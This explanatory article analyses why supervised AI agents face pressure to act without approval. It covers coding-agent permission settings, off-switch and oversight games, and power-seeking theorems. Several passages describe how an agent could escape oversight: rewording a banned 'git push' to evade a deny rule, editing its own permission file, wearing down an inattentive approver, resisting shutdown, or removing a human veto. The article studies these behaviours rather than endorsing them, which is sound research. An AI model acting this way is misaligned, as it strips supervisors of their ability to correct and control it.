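# Incentives for AI systems under human supervision to seek greater autonomy

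## Supervised AI systems, their authority and what supervision costs

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model, usually a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. It reads the results before choosing what to do next. An agent usually works under a supervisor, a person who can approve, correct or stop what it does. The supervisor's time costs money. Researchers who study incentives for autonomy ask whether this cost creates pressure for the agent to make more decisions without consulting the supervisor, and whether that pressure comes from the agent's own choices, its training, its supervisor, or the firm and market around it.

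Coding agents are a clear example of this arrangement. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, has a Manual mode in which it asks permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Suppose a developer asks it to fix a bug, and after changing a file with permission, it proposes to run the project's tests with the command `npm test`. According to Anthropic's documentation, the developer can say yes; say yes and stop the questions about commands of that kind; say yes and switch the session to "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions in the developer's place; or say no. The second and third answers also affect later actions, and the second applies to every later session in the same code repository.

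### Capability, authority and autonomy

Claude Code was already capable of running the tests, since the program was on the machine and the model knew the command. It lacked authority, which is permission to decide or do something without a human's approval. Autonomy is how much a system actually decides and does without human involvement. When the developer picks "don't ask again", the agent's capability stays the same, but its authority expands to cover one more family of commands. Its autonomy increases only when it next runs the tests without anyone having to approve it.

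OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual page for its coding agent Codex, describes two separate settings. The "sandbox mode" determines what Codex can technically access, and the "approval policy" determines when it must stop and ask. A user can let Codex work without ever asking for approval while limiting it to a read-only sandbox, where it can do very little.

An AI system may also be able to do things it is not permitted to do. For example, a developer may forbid Claude Code to run any command that begins with `git push`, which sends code to a shared server. Anthropic warns that the rule does not match the same push written as `git -C . push`, so other settings decide whether it runs. An agent that reworded the command to get around the ban would commit an overreach, an action outside the authority it was given, even if the software allowed the command and the push proved useful.

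An AI system's authority can change while the model stays the same. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, interactive terminal sessions in current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode unless someone chooses otherwise. A developer who repeatedly approves requests without reading them also keeps formal authority, the right to decide, while real authority, effective control over what happens, has shifted to the agent.

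### Five levels, by what is left for the user to do

A common way to grade AI agents is by the role they leave to the person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five such roles and illustrates each with the same imaginary agent. The agent has the same model and tools in every case, and it receives the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

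| Level and user's role | What the agent does with the request | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises reports while the user plans and leads the work | Agent acts only when called on or after approval |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads the reports while the user analyses the data | User can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point |
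| 3. Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks which literature to pursue | User can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4. Approver | Chooses sources and data, and returns for a password or a sign-off | User approves or refuses, and can say in advance what needs approval |
| 5. Observer | Delivers a finished report | Activity log and an emergency off-switch |

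The user's step from consultant at level 3 to approver at level 4 is easy to miss because the agent stops to ask in both cases. A level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the final report, whereas a level 4 agent has already picked a bullet-pointed format and asks the user to confirm it, which is a much smaller question.

Feng and colleagues mainly claim that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that a more capable agent need not have a higher level. The imaginary agent illustrates this well, but their proposed measurement fits the claim less well. They would run an agent on test tasks with no human help, add help round by round until it passes, and call it level 5 if it passes alone. This measures how much help an agent needs, which is close to capability, so a highly capable agent could score 5 even if its owner requires it to ask before every step. The scale also combines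 who plans and who approves in one level. Claude Code in Manual mode makes its own plans, like an agent at level 3 or 4, but asks before individual actions, like one at level 1.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is *designed* to operate without its user, which can differ from how much it does so in practice. An agent designed for level 4 operates very near level 5 if its approver stops reading the requests.

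### Who pays for a question

Supervision cost is the delay that asking, checking and approving cause, plus the attention and money they take. The agent, the supervisor and the organisation each bear part of it.

Delay counts against an agent only if a score records it. In reinforcement learning, a standard way of training agents, the system tries out actions, a program or a person gives the results a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes actions that led to high reward more likely. Designers often make later reward count for less by multiplying it by a factor just below one for each step that passes. With a factor of 0.99, a question that delays the completion of a task by ten steps reduces its reward by almost 10 per cent. A limit on the number of steps can have a similar effect, as can a deduction for each question. Agents receive no reward once they are at work, so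 lost reward affects their behaviour there only through the habits they formed in training.

Some agents do carry an explicit score into their work. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch for a research group at the University of Southern California. An assistant unsure whether its user would make a meeting could decide for itself or ask, and the user might not reply. The designers valued a decision made at time *t* as

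EQ(*t*) − W(*t*),

where EQ is the expected quality of the decision and W is a "wait cost" that grows, or at least never falls, until a deadline. The wait cost stood for colleagues sitting in a meeting room with no news. So the agent's cost was a copy of somebody else's, written into its score by people who wanted it to take their time seriously. If they had set W too high, the assistant would have treated questions as dearer than the people waiting did.

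Supervising an AI agent takes attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's user is normally also its overseer. While pursuing a goal, that person must judge each proposed step as an expert would, remember the agent's plan, and foresee what might go wrong. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling paper, treats this attention as a budget, in which every question about a harmless action uses some of the attention that a dangerous action will need. Even a question that takes one second to answer may therefore leave the supervisor less able to judge an action several questions later. With many agents running at once, the supervisor cannot read everything, and *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that the job becomes deciding which agents to look at.

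Human supervision costs the organisation the supervisor's wages and delays its output. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI complain that a team of agents cannot stop production every few minutes to wait for permission to load a web page. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) divides the human work needed to use, supervise and take responsibility for an agent by the human work the task would take without one. If the resulting ratio is 0, the agent needs no human work. At 1 it saves no work, and above 1 it creates more.

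In a hypothetical case, a task would take a developer two hours by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 40 minutes writing instructions and checking the result, and the agent asks 40 questions along the way. At 30 seconds each, the questions add 20 minutes, and the ratio of time with the agent to time without it is 60 over 120, or 0.5. If the developer studies each command for three minutes, the questions add two hours and the ratio rises to 1.33, so the firm would have done better without the agent. With no questions, the ratio would be 0.33. In this example, the agent saves time only if the developer reads quickly or the agent asks fewer questions, which creates pressure to reduce supervision.

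When an employee supervises an AI system, the employee gives up the attention and the employer pays the wage, whereas a freelancer bears both. Supervision can still be worthwhile because it gives the person a chance to stop a mistake before it happens, and the ratio leaves out the loss that mistake would have caused.

### Taking authority, asking for it, being handed it

People who say that an AI system "seeks autonomy" may mean that it acts beyond its authority, that it asks or argues for more authority, or that people widen its authority because supervising it is expensive. In the third case, the system may not have sought anything.

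To show that a system took authority, an observer needs a record of what it was allowed to do and a log of an action outside those limits. In auto mode, the reviewing model blocks Claude Code from sending keystrokes to its own terminal window to operate its own interface because, according to Anthropic, that counts as the agent changing its own permissions or oversight. A log of an agent sending those keystrokes would clearly show that it took authority. Much ordinary work is harder to judge because nobody has written down the limits of the authority granted, as when a user types "tidy up the old files".

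An agent that stops to ask "May I run the tests?" is leaving the decision to its supervisor, so an ordinary approval request like this is not evidence that it is seeking authority. Better evidence would be a request for standing permission, or an argument that some check is unnecessary, especially where the task does not call for either. The surrounding program, not the model, writes the "don't ask again" line in Claude Code's approval box, so repeated offers of this kind in a transcript reflect a choice Anthropic made.

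Evidence that people have handed over authority can be found in changes to a settings file, a default or a written procedure, preferably with a stated reason. The blog post *Stop asking me* (2026) describes one such change, prompted by repeated permission requests. A developer was in the middle of releasing software when Claude Code asked, for the fourteenth time, whether it could read some logs, a command the developer had already approved more than once in that session. The post first recommended a list of narrow permissions. After a week of use, the developer replaced it with permission for all shell commands except those on a list of forbidden ones. The agent kept asking, as it should, and ended up with far more authority than it had at the start. One developer's account doesn't show how common this is.

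These categories can overlap. Feng and colleagues ask how a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, might exploit an approver who has lost interest and gradually persuade them to approve risky actions. The result would look like a free human decision in the settings file. To detect the agent's influence, an investigator would have to compare its requests to attentive supervisors with its requests to inattentive ones.

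### Incentive, motive and behaviour

Trębacz and colleagues describe an incentive when they write that training an agent to finish tasks creates "pressure to treat an approval boundary as just another obstacle". Whether an agent acts on that incentive, and why, are separate questions.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) formally defines an "instrumental control incentive", which an agent can have over a feature of the world such as the approval requirement. The test imagines that the approval requirement alone responded as if the agent had made a different decision, while the agent's actual decision kept all its other effects. The agent has the incentive if some such change would alter its expected score under every optimal policy, where a policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation. Controlling the requirement is then a means of scoring well. A side effect that has no influence on the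 score does not count.

This is a fact about a task and its best solutions, but actual systems are not always optimal. Training may never have led a given system to discover that approval requirements can be changed. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) therefore claims only that incentives predict behaviour "(imperfectly)" if the agent is smart enough to do what serves its goals.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) sets out a test for motive from earlier work. An agent intends an effect if it would be willing to act differently once that effect was certain to happen anyway. For example, an agent repairing a broken software test might also edit the file that lists its permissions, widening them. A researcher could tell the agent that the permissions will be widened tomorrow whatever it does, then run the task again. If the agent now leaves the file alone, it probably made the first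 edit to get the wider permissions. If it makes the same edit, the wider permissions were more likely a by-product of the repair. The new message might change a language model's behaviour for other reasons, so a single pair of runs would prove little.

An agent can also overstep without any incentive to seek autonomy, because it misread an instruction or nobody told it where the limit was. It would then overstep just as often if asking questions were no burden. To link overreach to the burden of supervision, an experimenter has to vary how burdensome it is to ask and see whether the amount of overreach changes.

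## When it pays an agent to act without asking

A question to a supervisor is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve the decision enough to outweigh the drawbacks of asking. A short formula from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models when a robot would let a human switch it off, makes this comparison exact.

### The off-switch game

A robot is considering one action, which is worth some amount U to a human. The human knows what U is, but the robot knows only how likely its possible values are. The robot moves first and has three options:

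1. act at once, which gives the human no chance to intervene;
2. announce the action and wait, so that the human can allow it or switch the robot off;
3. switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The robot's only goal is to make the outcome as good as possible for the human, so if it acts without asking, it does so because of its beliefs and not a selfish aim.

A robot that does not consult the human acts if the average value of U, written E[U], is above 0, and otherwise switches itself off. It can expect max(E[U], 0). If it waits, and the human judges correctly, good actions go ahead and the human stops the bad ones, so it can expect E[max(U, 0)]. Asking is therefore worth

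E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This value is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot believes that the action could either help or do harm. A robot that is 99 per cent sure that its action will help still does slightly better by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

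But this game has no penalty for waiting. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the main results depend on human feedback carrying no penalty. If asking a question lowers the robot's utility by *c*, the robot does better to ask only when the value of asking is greater than *c*. For the robot that is 99 per cent sure, that value may be tiny, so even a small penalty can make acting the better choice.

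### A worked example

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a batch of old files. There is a 90 per cent chance that nobody needs them, in which case the deletion is worth +10 to the supervisor. There is a 10 per cent chance that they include customer records, in which case it is worth −50.

If the agent deletes the files without asking, the supervisor's expected payoff is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If the agent asks and the supervisor judges correctly, the supervisor gets 10 when the files are useless and 0 when they are not, so the expected payoff is 9. Asking adds 9 − 4 = 5 because it avoids a 10 per cent chance of losing 50.

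Suppose the agent's score includes only −10 of the loss. It might count the work of restoring the files but not the harm to the customers. Deleting without asking then has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and asking first adds only 1. If each question takes 2 off both the agent's score and the value to the supervisor, asking leaves the supervisor better off by 3 but lowers the agent's expected score by 1, so an agent that maximises its score deletes the files without asking.

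The table varies one factor at a time. "Wrong" means the supervisor refuses a good action or approves a bad one, with the same probability for each.

| Case | Value of asking to the supervisor | Value by the agent's count | Cost of a question | What each side's figures favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 1 | 2 | Supervisor: ask. Agent: act |
| Cheap question | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | Both: ask |
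| Expensive question | 5 | 1 | 6 | Both: act |
| Chance of harm 2% | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | Both: act |
| Chance of harm 30% | 7 | 3 | 2 | Both: ask |
| Supervisor wrong 10% of the time | 3.6 | 0 | 2 | Supervisor: ask. Agent: act |
| Supervisor wrong 25% of the time | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2 | Both: act |

When a question costs between 1 and 5, asking it is worthwhile for the supervisor but not for the agent, so their interests conflict. The conflict would disappear if the agent counted the whole loss. The cost of supervision does not create the conflict by itself, since at a cost of 6 the supervisor would also rather not be asked.

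The chance of harm matters in a similar way. At a cost of 2, the supervisor benefits from being asked once the chance of harm passes 4 per cent, but the agent scores better by asking only from 20 per cent. The disagreement is worst just below 20 per cent. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the agent still deletes the files without asking, even though the supervisor would rather it did nothing.

An agent can make the same mistake even if it counts the loss correctly. If it believes the chance of harm is 1 per cent when it is really 10, it values asking at 0.5 instead of 5 and acts without asking. A log of the deletion would look the same whether the agent undervalued the harm or underestimated its probability, but correcting the first error requires a better score, while correcting the second requires better-calibrated beliefs.

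These figures all concern a single decision. A standing permission to delete files could be worth much more to an agent than skipping one question, because the agent would no longer have to ask before each later deletion.

### Agents that calculate the value of a question

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that compares asking the user a question with acting immediately. It uses a language model to list several things the user may have meant and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, estimates the value of the action it would take after that answer, and subtracts a penalty for the user's effort in reading and replying. REVOIR asks only if the result is higher than the estimated value of acting now.

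In household planning tests where a language model played the user, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked, by around 6 points, so asking less did not make its work worse. Ordinary reasoning models given the same tasks asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort rose.

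Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested a version of a question-answering task in which the user could correct the assistant afterwards. By REVOIR's measure, asking first often had no benefit in this version. The file example shows why. If the supervisor could undo a wrong deletion at a total cost of 5, asking beforehand would save only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. An agent that acts without asking may therefore serve its supervisor well when its actions are easy to reverse, provided it judges correctly that they are.

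### Supervisors who make mistakes

The off-switch game's result depends on the supervisor judging correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's judgment of what it should do is quite reliable and the toddler's is not, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) calculates the value of waiting for the human's decision, whatever the robot believes and however often the human errs. The robot adds the value of two cases, one in which the human allows a good action and one in which the human wrongly allows a bad one. (The printed theorem multiplies the second case by the probability that the human is right; the proof has the correct term.) In the file example, if the supervisor is wrong with probability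 *e*, a question is worth 5 − 14*e* before subtracting any penalty for asking, because each mistake either blocks an action worth +10 or allows one worth −50. The agent calculates the question's value as 1 − 10*e*, so at an error rate above 10 per cent it would score better, by its own count, by acting even if there were no penalty for asking.

The kind of mistake the supervisor makes also matters. Asking a supervisor who approves everything is worth 0, since the agent ends up doing what it would have done anyway. If each question also carries a loss of 2, an agent that counts every loss correctly will stop asking. Asking a supervisor who blocks every harmful action but also refuses a third of the good ones is worth 2, which only offsets that loss.

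Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a gentler pattern of error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. The chance that their human approves an action is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 10, the supervisor in the file example would approve the good deletion 73 per cent of the time and the harmful one less than 1 per cent of the time. That supervisor is wrong in about 24 per cent of cases overall, yet the question is still worth about 2.5. With the same number of mistakes spread evenly over good and bad actions, it would be worth only 1.6, less than it costs. An agent that tracks only how often its supervisor is wrong could therefore stop asking too soon.

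For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split the value of asking into two parts:

σ² × S − |μ| × P(C).

S is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to approve as the action gets better. P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first part is the benefit of informed corrections, and the second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The benefit is small if the robot is very sure (low σ²) or if the human hardly distinguishes good actions from bad ones (low S).

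Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object to how Wängberg and colleagues describe human error, because the irrational human in that work tries to get the worst outcome. Benavoli and colleagues instead model a person who chooses almost at random between options that are nearly equally good. In one example, their robot learns a person's taste in risotto from the person's choices between recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot still leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

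### Agents that are sure of themselves

If a robot is completely certain of an action's value, U, it gains nothing by asking a perfect supervisor and loses by asking one who is ever wrong. Suppose it knows that an action is worth +10 and that the human will refuse it 1 per cent of the time. Asking then lowers the average payoff by 0.1, even if it takes no time or effort. If the robot's certainty is justified, acting without asking is better for the human too.

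*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends this case to a robot that receives a series of orders. The robot uses them to estimate what the human cares about, then takes the action that is best by its estimate, whether or not the human ordered it. The paper proves that the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that it obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. In the paper's simulations, the robot obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are right. The less rational the human, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, though it takes longer to learn.

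Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, likewise hold that a machine that always does as it is told is not useful and may be unsafe. They add that machines are sometimes wrong too, so people should not always accept a machine's refusal.

These arguments justify disobedience by a robot that understands its human well. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about obeys less than it should, and can do worse than a robot that always obeys. The agent in the file example has this flaw. It leaves out most of the harm to customers and could not detect the omission from its own figures. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of obedience while their models of people remain poor.

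A designer could instead make the agent less certain about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of their game where the robot receives a noisy signal of the human's preferences. More uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but past a certain point it reduced the value the robot produced. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and excess uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. So a designer who wants an agent to ask more often than its evidence warrants has to accept a less useful agent.

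### When each side knows something the other does not

Garber and colleagues show that an agent can do better by acting without asking, even if its supervisor is perfectly rational and wants the same outcome, and asking carries no penalty. In their example, an agent has code that deletes files. The agent knows whether the code suits an old or a new operating system, and the supervisor knows which system the computer runs. All four combinations of code and system are equally likely.

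| Computer runs | Old-system code | New-system code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks permission to run its code, the human does not learn which system the code is for. The human then does best by saying yes on a new system and no on an old one, which yields an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs old-system code at once and asks only about new-system code, because when it acts alone it sometimes gains 3 and at worst loses 1.

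If the agent could tell the human which code it had, the human could make every decision correctly and the average would rise to 2. The agent would then no longer gain by acting without asking. However, Garber and colleagues warn that giving the human only somewhat more information, or allowing only limited communication, sometimes makes it best for the agent to ask less.

### The Oversight Game

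The off-switch game covers one decision by an agent that reasons about what the human wants. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study a long series of decisions in which both the agent and the supervisor learn when oversight is worthwhile. They add a layer of control around an existing AI system without retraining it. Each step runs as follows:

1. The existing system proposes an action.
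2. The agent's control layer chooses to *play*, which means going ahead, or to *ask*.
3. At the same time, the human chooses to *trust* or to *oversee*.
4. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the action or shut the system down. In the other three combinations, the proposed action goes ahead.

The human cannot stop an agent that plays, meaning one that acts without asking. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible. In this game the agent has authority to act at every step, so playing is not overreach, even when it turns out badly.

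Their main result concerns games with a "shared potential". This is a single function, Φ, that rises and falls by exactly as much as a player's own expected total reward whenever that player alone changes strategy. Each player's total then has two parts:

- agent's total = Φ + a remainder that depends only on what the human does;
- human's total = Φ + a remainder that depends only on what the agent does.

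Overman and Bayati also make an "ask-burden assumption", which requires that the human's remainder not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing in some situation. This rules out cases in which being asked benefits the human in a way that Φ does not include.

Under these two conditions, their Theorem 1 shows that if the agent does at least as well by switching from ask to play in one situation, the human does at least as well too. This is because the human has not changed strategy, so the agent's remainder stays the same and any gain for the agent is an equal gain in Φ. The human's total changes by that gain plus the change in the human's own remainder, which is not negative under the ask-burden assumption. A sequence of such switches leaves the human no worse off for the same reason, as long as the human's strategy stays fixed.

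### Whether a gain for the agent is harmless to the supervisor

In the file example, the agent gains 1 by deleting the files without asking, and the supervisor loses 3. This does not contradict the theorem because the example fails its first condition. Suppose the agent has asked, and the supervisor switches from trusting to overseeing. The supervisor's payoffs require Φ to rise by 5, the value of catching the mistake, but the agent's payoffs require it to rise by 1, so no function can satisfy both.

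The simplest way for a designer to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, which then serves as the potential and leaves no remainders. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward with a large deduction for an unsafe action and separate small deductions when the agent asks and when the human oversees. They prove that, with this reward, some pair of strategies avoids every unsafe action with the least possible oversight, and neither player alone can reduce that oversight without making the pair unsafe.

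They also describe an arrangement without identical rewards, in which the human can intervene only by shutting the system down and each question burdens the human. The ask-burden assumption then holds if the human values the proposed action at least as highly as the agent does, though the proof assumes the shared potential. In the file example, the supervisor values the unasked deletion at 4 and the agent values it at 8, so this condition also fails. It fails whenever an agent overlooks part of the harm its action may do, which is when a supervisor most needs protection.

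Overman and Bayati write in the plain-language summary of *The Oversight Game* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) that they design the rewards to make cooperation the natural outcome. They treat their conditions as a specification that the designer must satisfy, and do not claim that ordinary agents satisfy them. The abstract states that a gain from more autonomy "cannot decrease the human's value", which is therefore true of systems built to that specification.

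Even then, the guarantee covers only the reward that the designer wrote down. If the designer enters −10 instead of −50 for the lost files in the shared reward, both conditions of the theorem still hold exactly. The agent deletes the files, and the reward labelled as the human's goes up by 1, but the actual supervisor is 3 worse off. The agent also deletes the files if the supervisor bears only −10 of the loss and the customers bear the rest. In that case, the agent and supervisor both do better if the agent doesn't ask, but the customers are worse off.

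Overman and Bayati offer two weaker guarantees for cases where the conditions hold only roughly. The first requires that the agent's and the human's expected totals never differ by more than δ. If the agent then gains more than 2δ by playing instead of asking, the human gains too. In the file example, δ is 4, so the agent would have to gain more than 8 for the guarantee to apply, but it gains only 1.

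The second guarantee applies when each player's reward at each step consists of a shared part plus a private part no larger than κ. If the agent gains by switching to play, the human can lose at most

4κ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the factor that makes later rewards count for less. For the single decision about the files, κ is 2 and γ is 0, so the limit is 8 and the supervisor's loss of 3 falls within it. Over long tasks the limit becomes very loose. With γ = 0.99, it is 400 times κ. A small private advantage at each step can add up to a large permitted loss.

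### Tests in a grid and with language models

Overman and Bayati first tested the game in a simulated 10-by-12 grid. They trained a system to reach a goal along dirt paths, then froze it and put lava across the paths in three places. The simulated human could recognise danger but did not know the way to the goal, and corrected the system by choosing a random safe move. An unsafe move carried a penalty of 50 for both players, while asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 0.1.

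At the start of training, the agent asked and the human oversaw about half the time, and about 15 per cent of runs or moves ended in lava (the violation rate).

Violations fell to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and both players' rate of intervention eventually settled at 28.2 per cent. The agent learned to ask near the lava and to go ahead elsewhere.

In a second version, asking reduced the agent's reward by 0.05 and overseeing reduced the human's by 0.5. The agent asked at about 40 per cent of steps and the human oversaw at about 32 per cent, again with no violations. This was better than the second guarantee ensured, since with κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 it would have allowed the human a loss of 200, as much as from four unsafe moves. But the players still shared the full penalty for lava, which gave the agent a strong reason to ask.

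The larger test used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email or a payment service. In one, a user asks the assistant to give everyone invited to a party access through a smart lock. The request doesn't specify which emails count as invitations or when the guests' access should end. Overman and Bayati estimate an average score of −32 for never asking. They estimate −18 for asking at every step, because each question and each check lowers the score by 3. Asking only about the two unclear points gives a positive score.

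Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters, one playing the agent and the other the human, on 114 of the scenarios and tested them on the other 30. Over ten training runs, the agent learned to ask at 99.4 per cent of risky steps and 3.9 per cent of safe ones. The copy playing the human oversaw 99.8 per cent of risky steps and 2.7 per cent of safe ones.

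Much of this training taught the models when not to ask. At safe steps, the models' intervention rates fell from between 40 and 50 per cent to below 10 per cent. Both intervened at around 85 per cent of risky steps from the beginning, probably because their instructions told them to do so when a task was ambiguous or risky. The descriptions of risky steps also made the problem fairly plain, for instance by pointing out that the user had given no end time.

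The scenarios made supervision more reliable than it usually is. Whenever the agent asked and the other model oversaw, the step was safe, so the supervisor's error rate was zero by design. No real person took part, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with human overseers to future work. In both the grid and the tool-use scenarios, the full penalty for harm counted against the agent, so neither experiment tested an agent that counts only part of the damage, like the one deleting files.

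## Lasting authority as a means to an agent's goals

The further ahead an agent's goals extend, the more a standing permission is worth to it compared with skipping a single request for approval. If they extend far enough, the agent may have a much stronger incentive to change its permissions than to ignore them once.

### What removing an approval rule is worth

Suppose a rule obliges an agent to get approval for *n* decisions in each period. Each question lowers the agent's score by *c* and the answer raises it by *v* on average, so a compulsory question costs the agent *c* − *v* overall. If γ again discounts later rewards, and the rule would otherwise last indefinitely, removing it is worth

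*n*(*c* − *v*) + γ*n*(*c* − *v*) + γ²*n*(*c* − *v*) + … = *n*(*c* − *v*) / (1 − γ).

The file-deleting agent described earlier lost 2 by asking and valued the answer at 1, so it gained 1 by skipping a question. If it has to ask 20 times a day, removing the rule that requires it to ask is worth 20 / (1 − 0.9) = 200 to it when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0, only today counts, and removing the rule is worth 20. If the effort and risk of removing the rule are equivalent to a loss of 50 for the agent, the attempt is worthwhile only when γ is above 0.6. The supervisor values each answer at 5, so it loses a net 3 per skipped question, or 600 in total when γ is 0.9.

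The figure also depends on how long the agent would benefit. If its goal ends with today's session, removing the rule is worth 20 whatever γ is. With three days left and γ = 0.9, it is worth about 54. If the supervisor has a 10 per cent chance of restoring the rule each day, the figure of 200 drops to about 105. An agent therefore has less reason to seek permissions that expire or that a supervisor can easily withdraw.

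The formula assumes that the agent stops asking once the rule is gone, but an agent that can choose when to ask does better. Suppose 15 of its 20 daily decisions are routine, with an answer worth 0.2, and five are risky, with an answer worth 5. Never asking would gain it 15 × 1.8 − 5 × 3 = 12 a day, while asking only about the risky decisions would gain it 15 × 1.8 = 27. So this agent has an incentive to gain the authority to decide when to ask, and it would still consult its supervisor about the risky decisions.

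In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) makes a broader argument about human overrides of an agent with a "settled" goal, meaning that the agent gives an override no credit either as evidence about what the goal should be or as a correction of its own errors. The possibility of an override lowers such an agent's expected achievement of almost any goal. In the formula above, *v* would then be zero or negative. With *v* at −1, removing the rule would be worth 600 to the agent instead of 200.

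Clark does not predict how the agent would respond. It might comply, make itself indispensable, influence its overseers or remove their veto, depending on the downsides of each. Clark also accepts that an agent uncertain about its objective can prefer to defer, as in the off-switch game, and says the evidence that real systems have settled goals is contested.

A benevolent goal would not necessarily remove this incentive. An agent that aims at human welfare has a reason not to harm people, but it can make an override less likely without harming anyone. The overseers could keep their formal authority but lose the real authority to change anything. Clark points out that even if the agent's methods did harm the overseers, they are usually a small part of the population whose total welfare the agent aims to increase. One overseer among a million people of equal weight would count for about a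 millionth of the total.

### Why many goals favour more options

The general argument for expecting agents to seek authority starts from the fact that some things help with many different goals. Money, permissions and continued operation are useful whether an agent is meant to cure a disease or sell shoes. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who concluded in 2012 that a broad range of intelligent agents would probably pursue such things. Researchers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. "Instrumental" means that the agent values these things as a means to its goals, not for their own sake.

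Stephen Omohundro had earlier argued, as Clark recounts, that without special precautions a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources, because both would help it win. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's shorter version: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

The argument applies to an approval rule only if the agent's goal depends on what happens later and the agent can work out that fewer restrictions would help. The agent must also have a way to loosen the restrictions whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and nothing else in its goal can give it a reason not to.

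Turner and colleagues turned part of this argument into theorems. They use a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the actions the agent can take in each, and the chance that each action leads to each next state. They leave the rewards unspecified and ask which actions are best under most possible rewards.

They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

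Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can expect starting from state *s*. *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't control it. The formula averages over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward.

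Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state for good. That state's reward averages 1/2, so the agent's power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, whose reward averages 2/3, so it has more power, whatever its goal turns out to be.

The theorems then compare actions. In a simple example, going left leads to one lasting outcome, A, while going right lets the agent choose between B and C. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes. Going right is best in the four that give the 3 to B or C, and going left is best in the other two. Swapping the rewards of A and B turns any reward function that makes left better into one that makes right better, so left cannot be best in more than half of the arrangements. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write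 that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

Shutdown is an extreme case because it is a dead end, while other actions usually lead to many possible outcomes. Turner and colleagues prove that an agent maximising its long-run average reward tends to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most ways of rewarding the final states make it best not to be eaten immediately, although few of them resemble the game's real score. The tendency can disappear when γ is 0. If rewards are random and independent, an action that leads to one next state is then as likely to be best as any other such action, however many options lie beyond that state. This fits the approval-rule formula, in which a shorter time horizon also weakens the incentive.

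### From the theorems to trained systems

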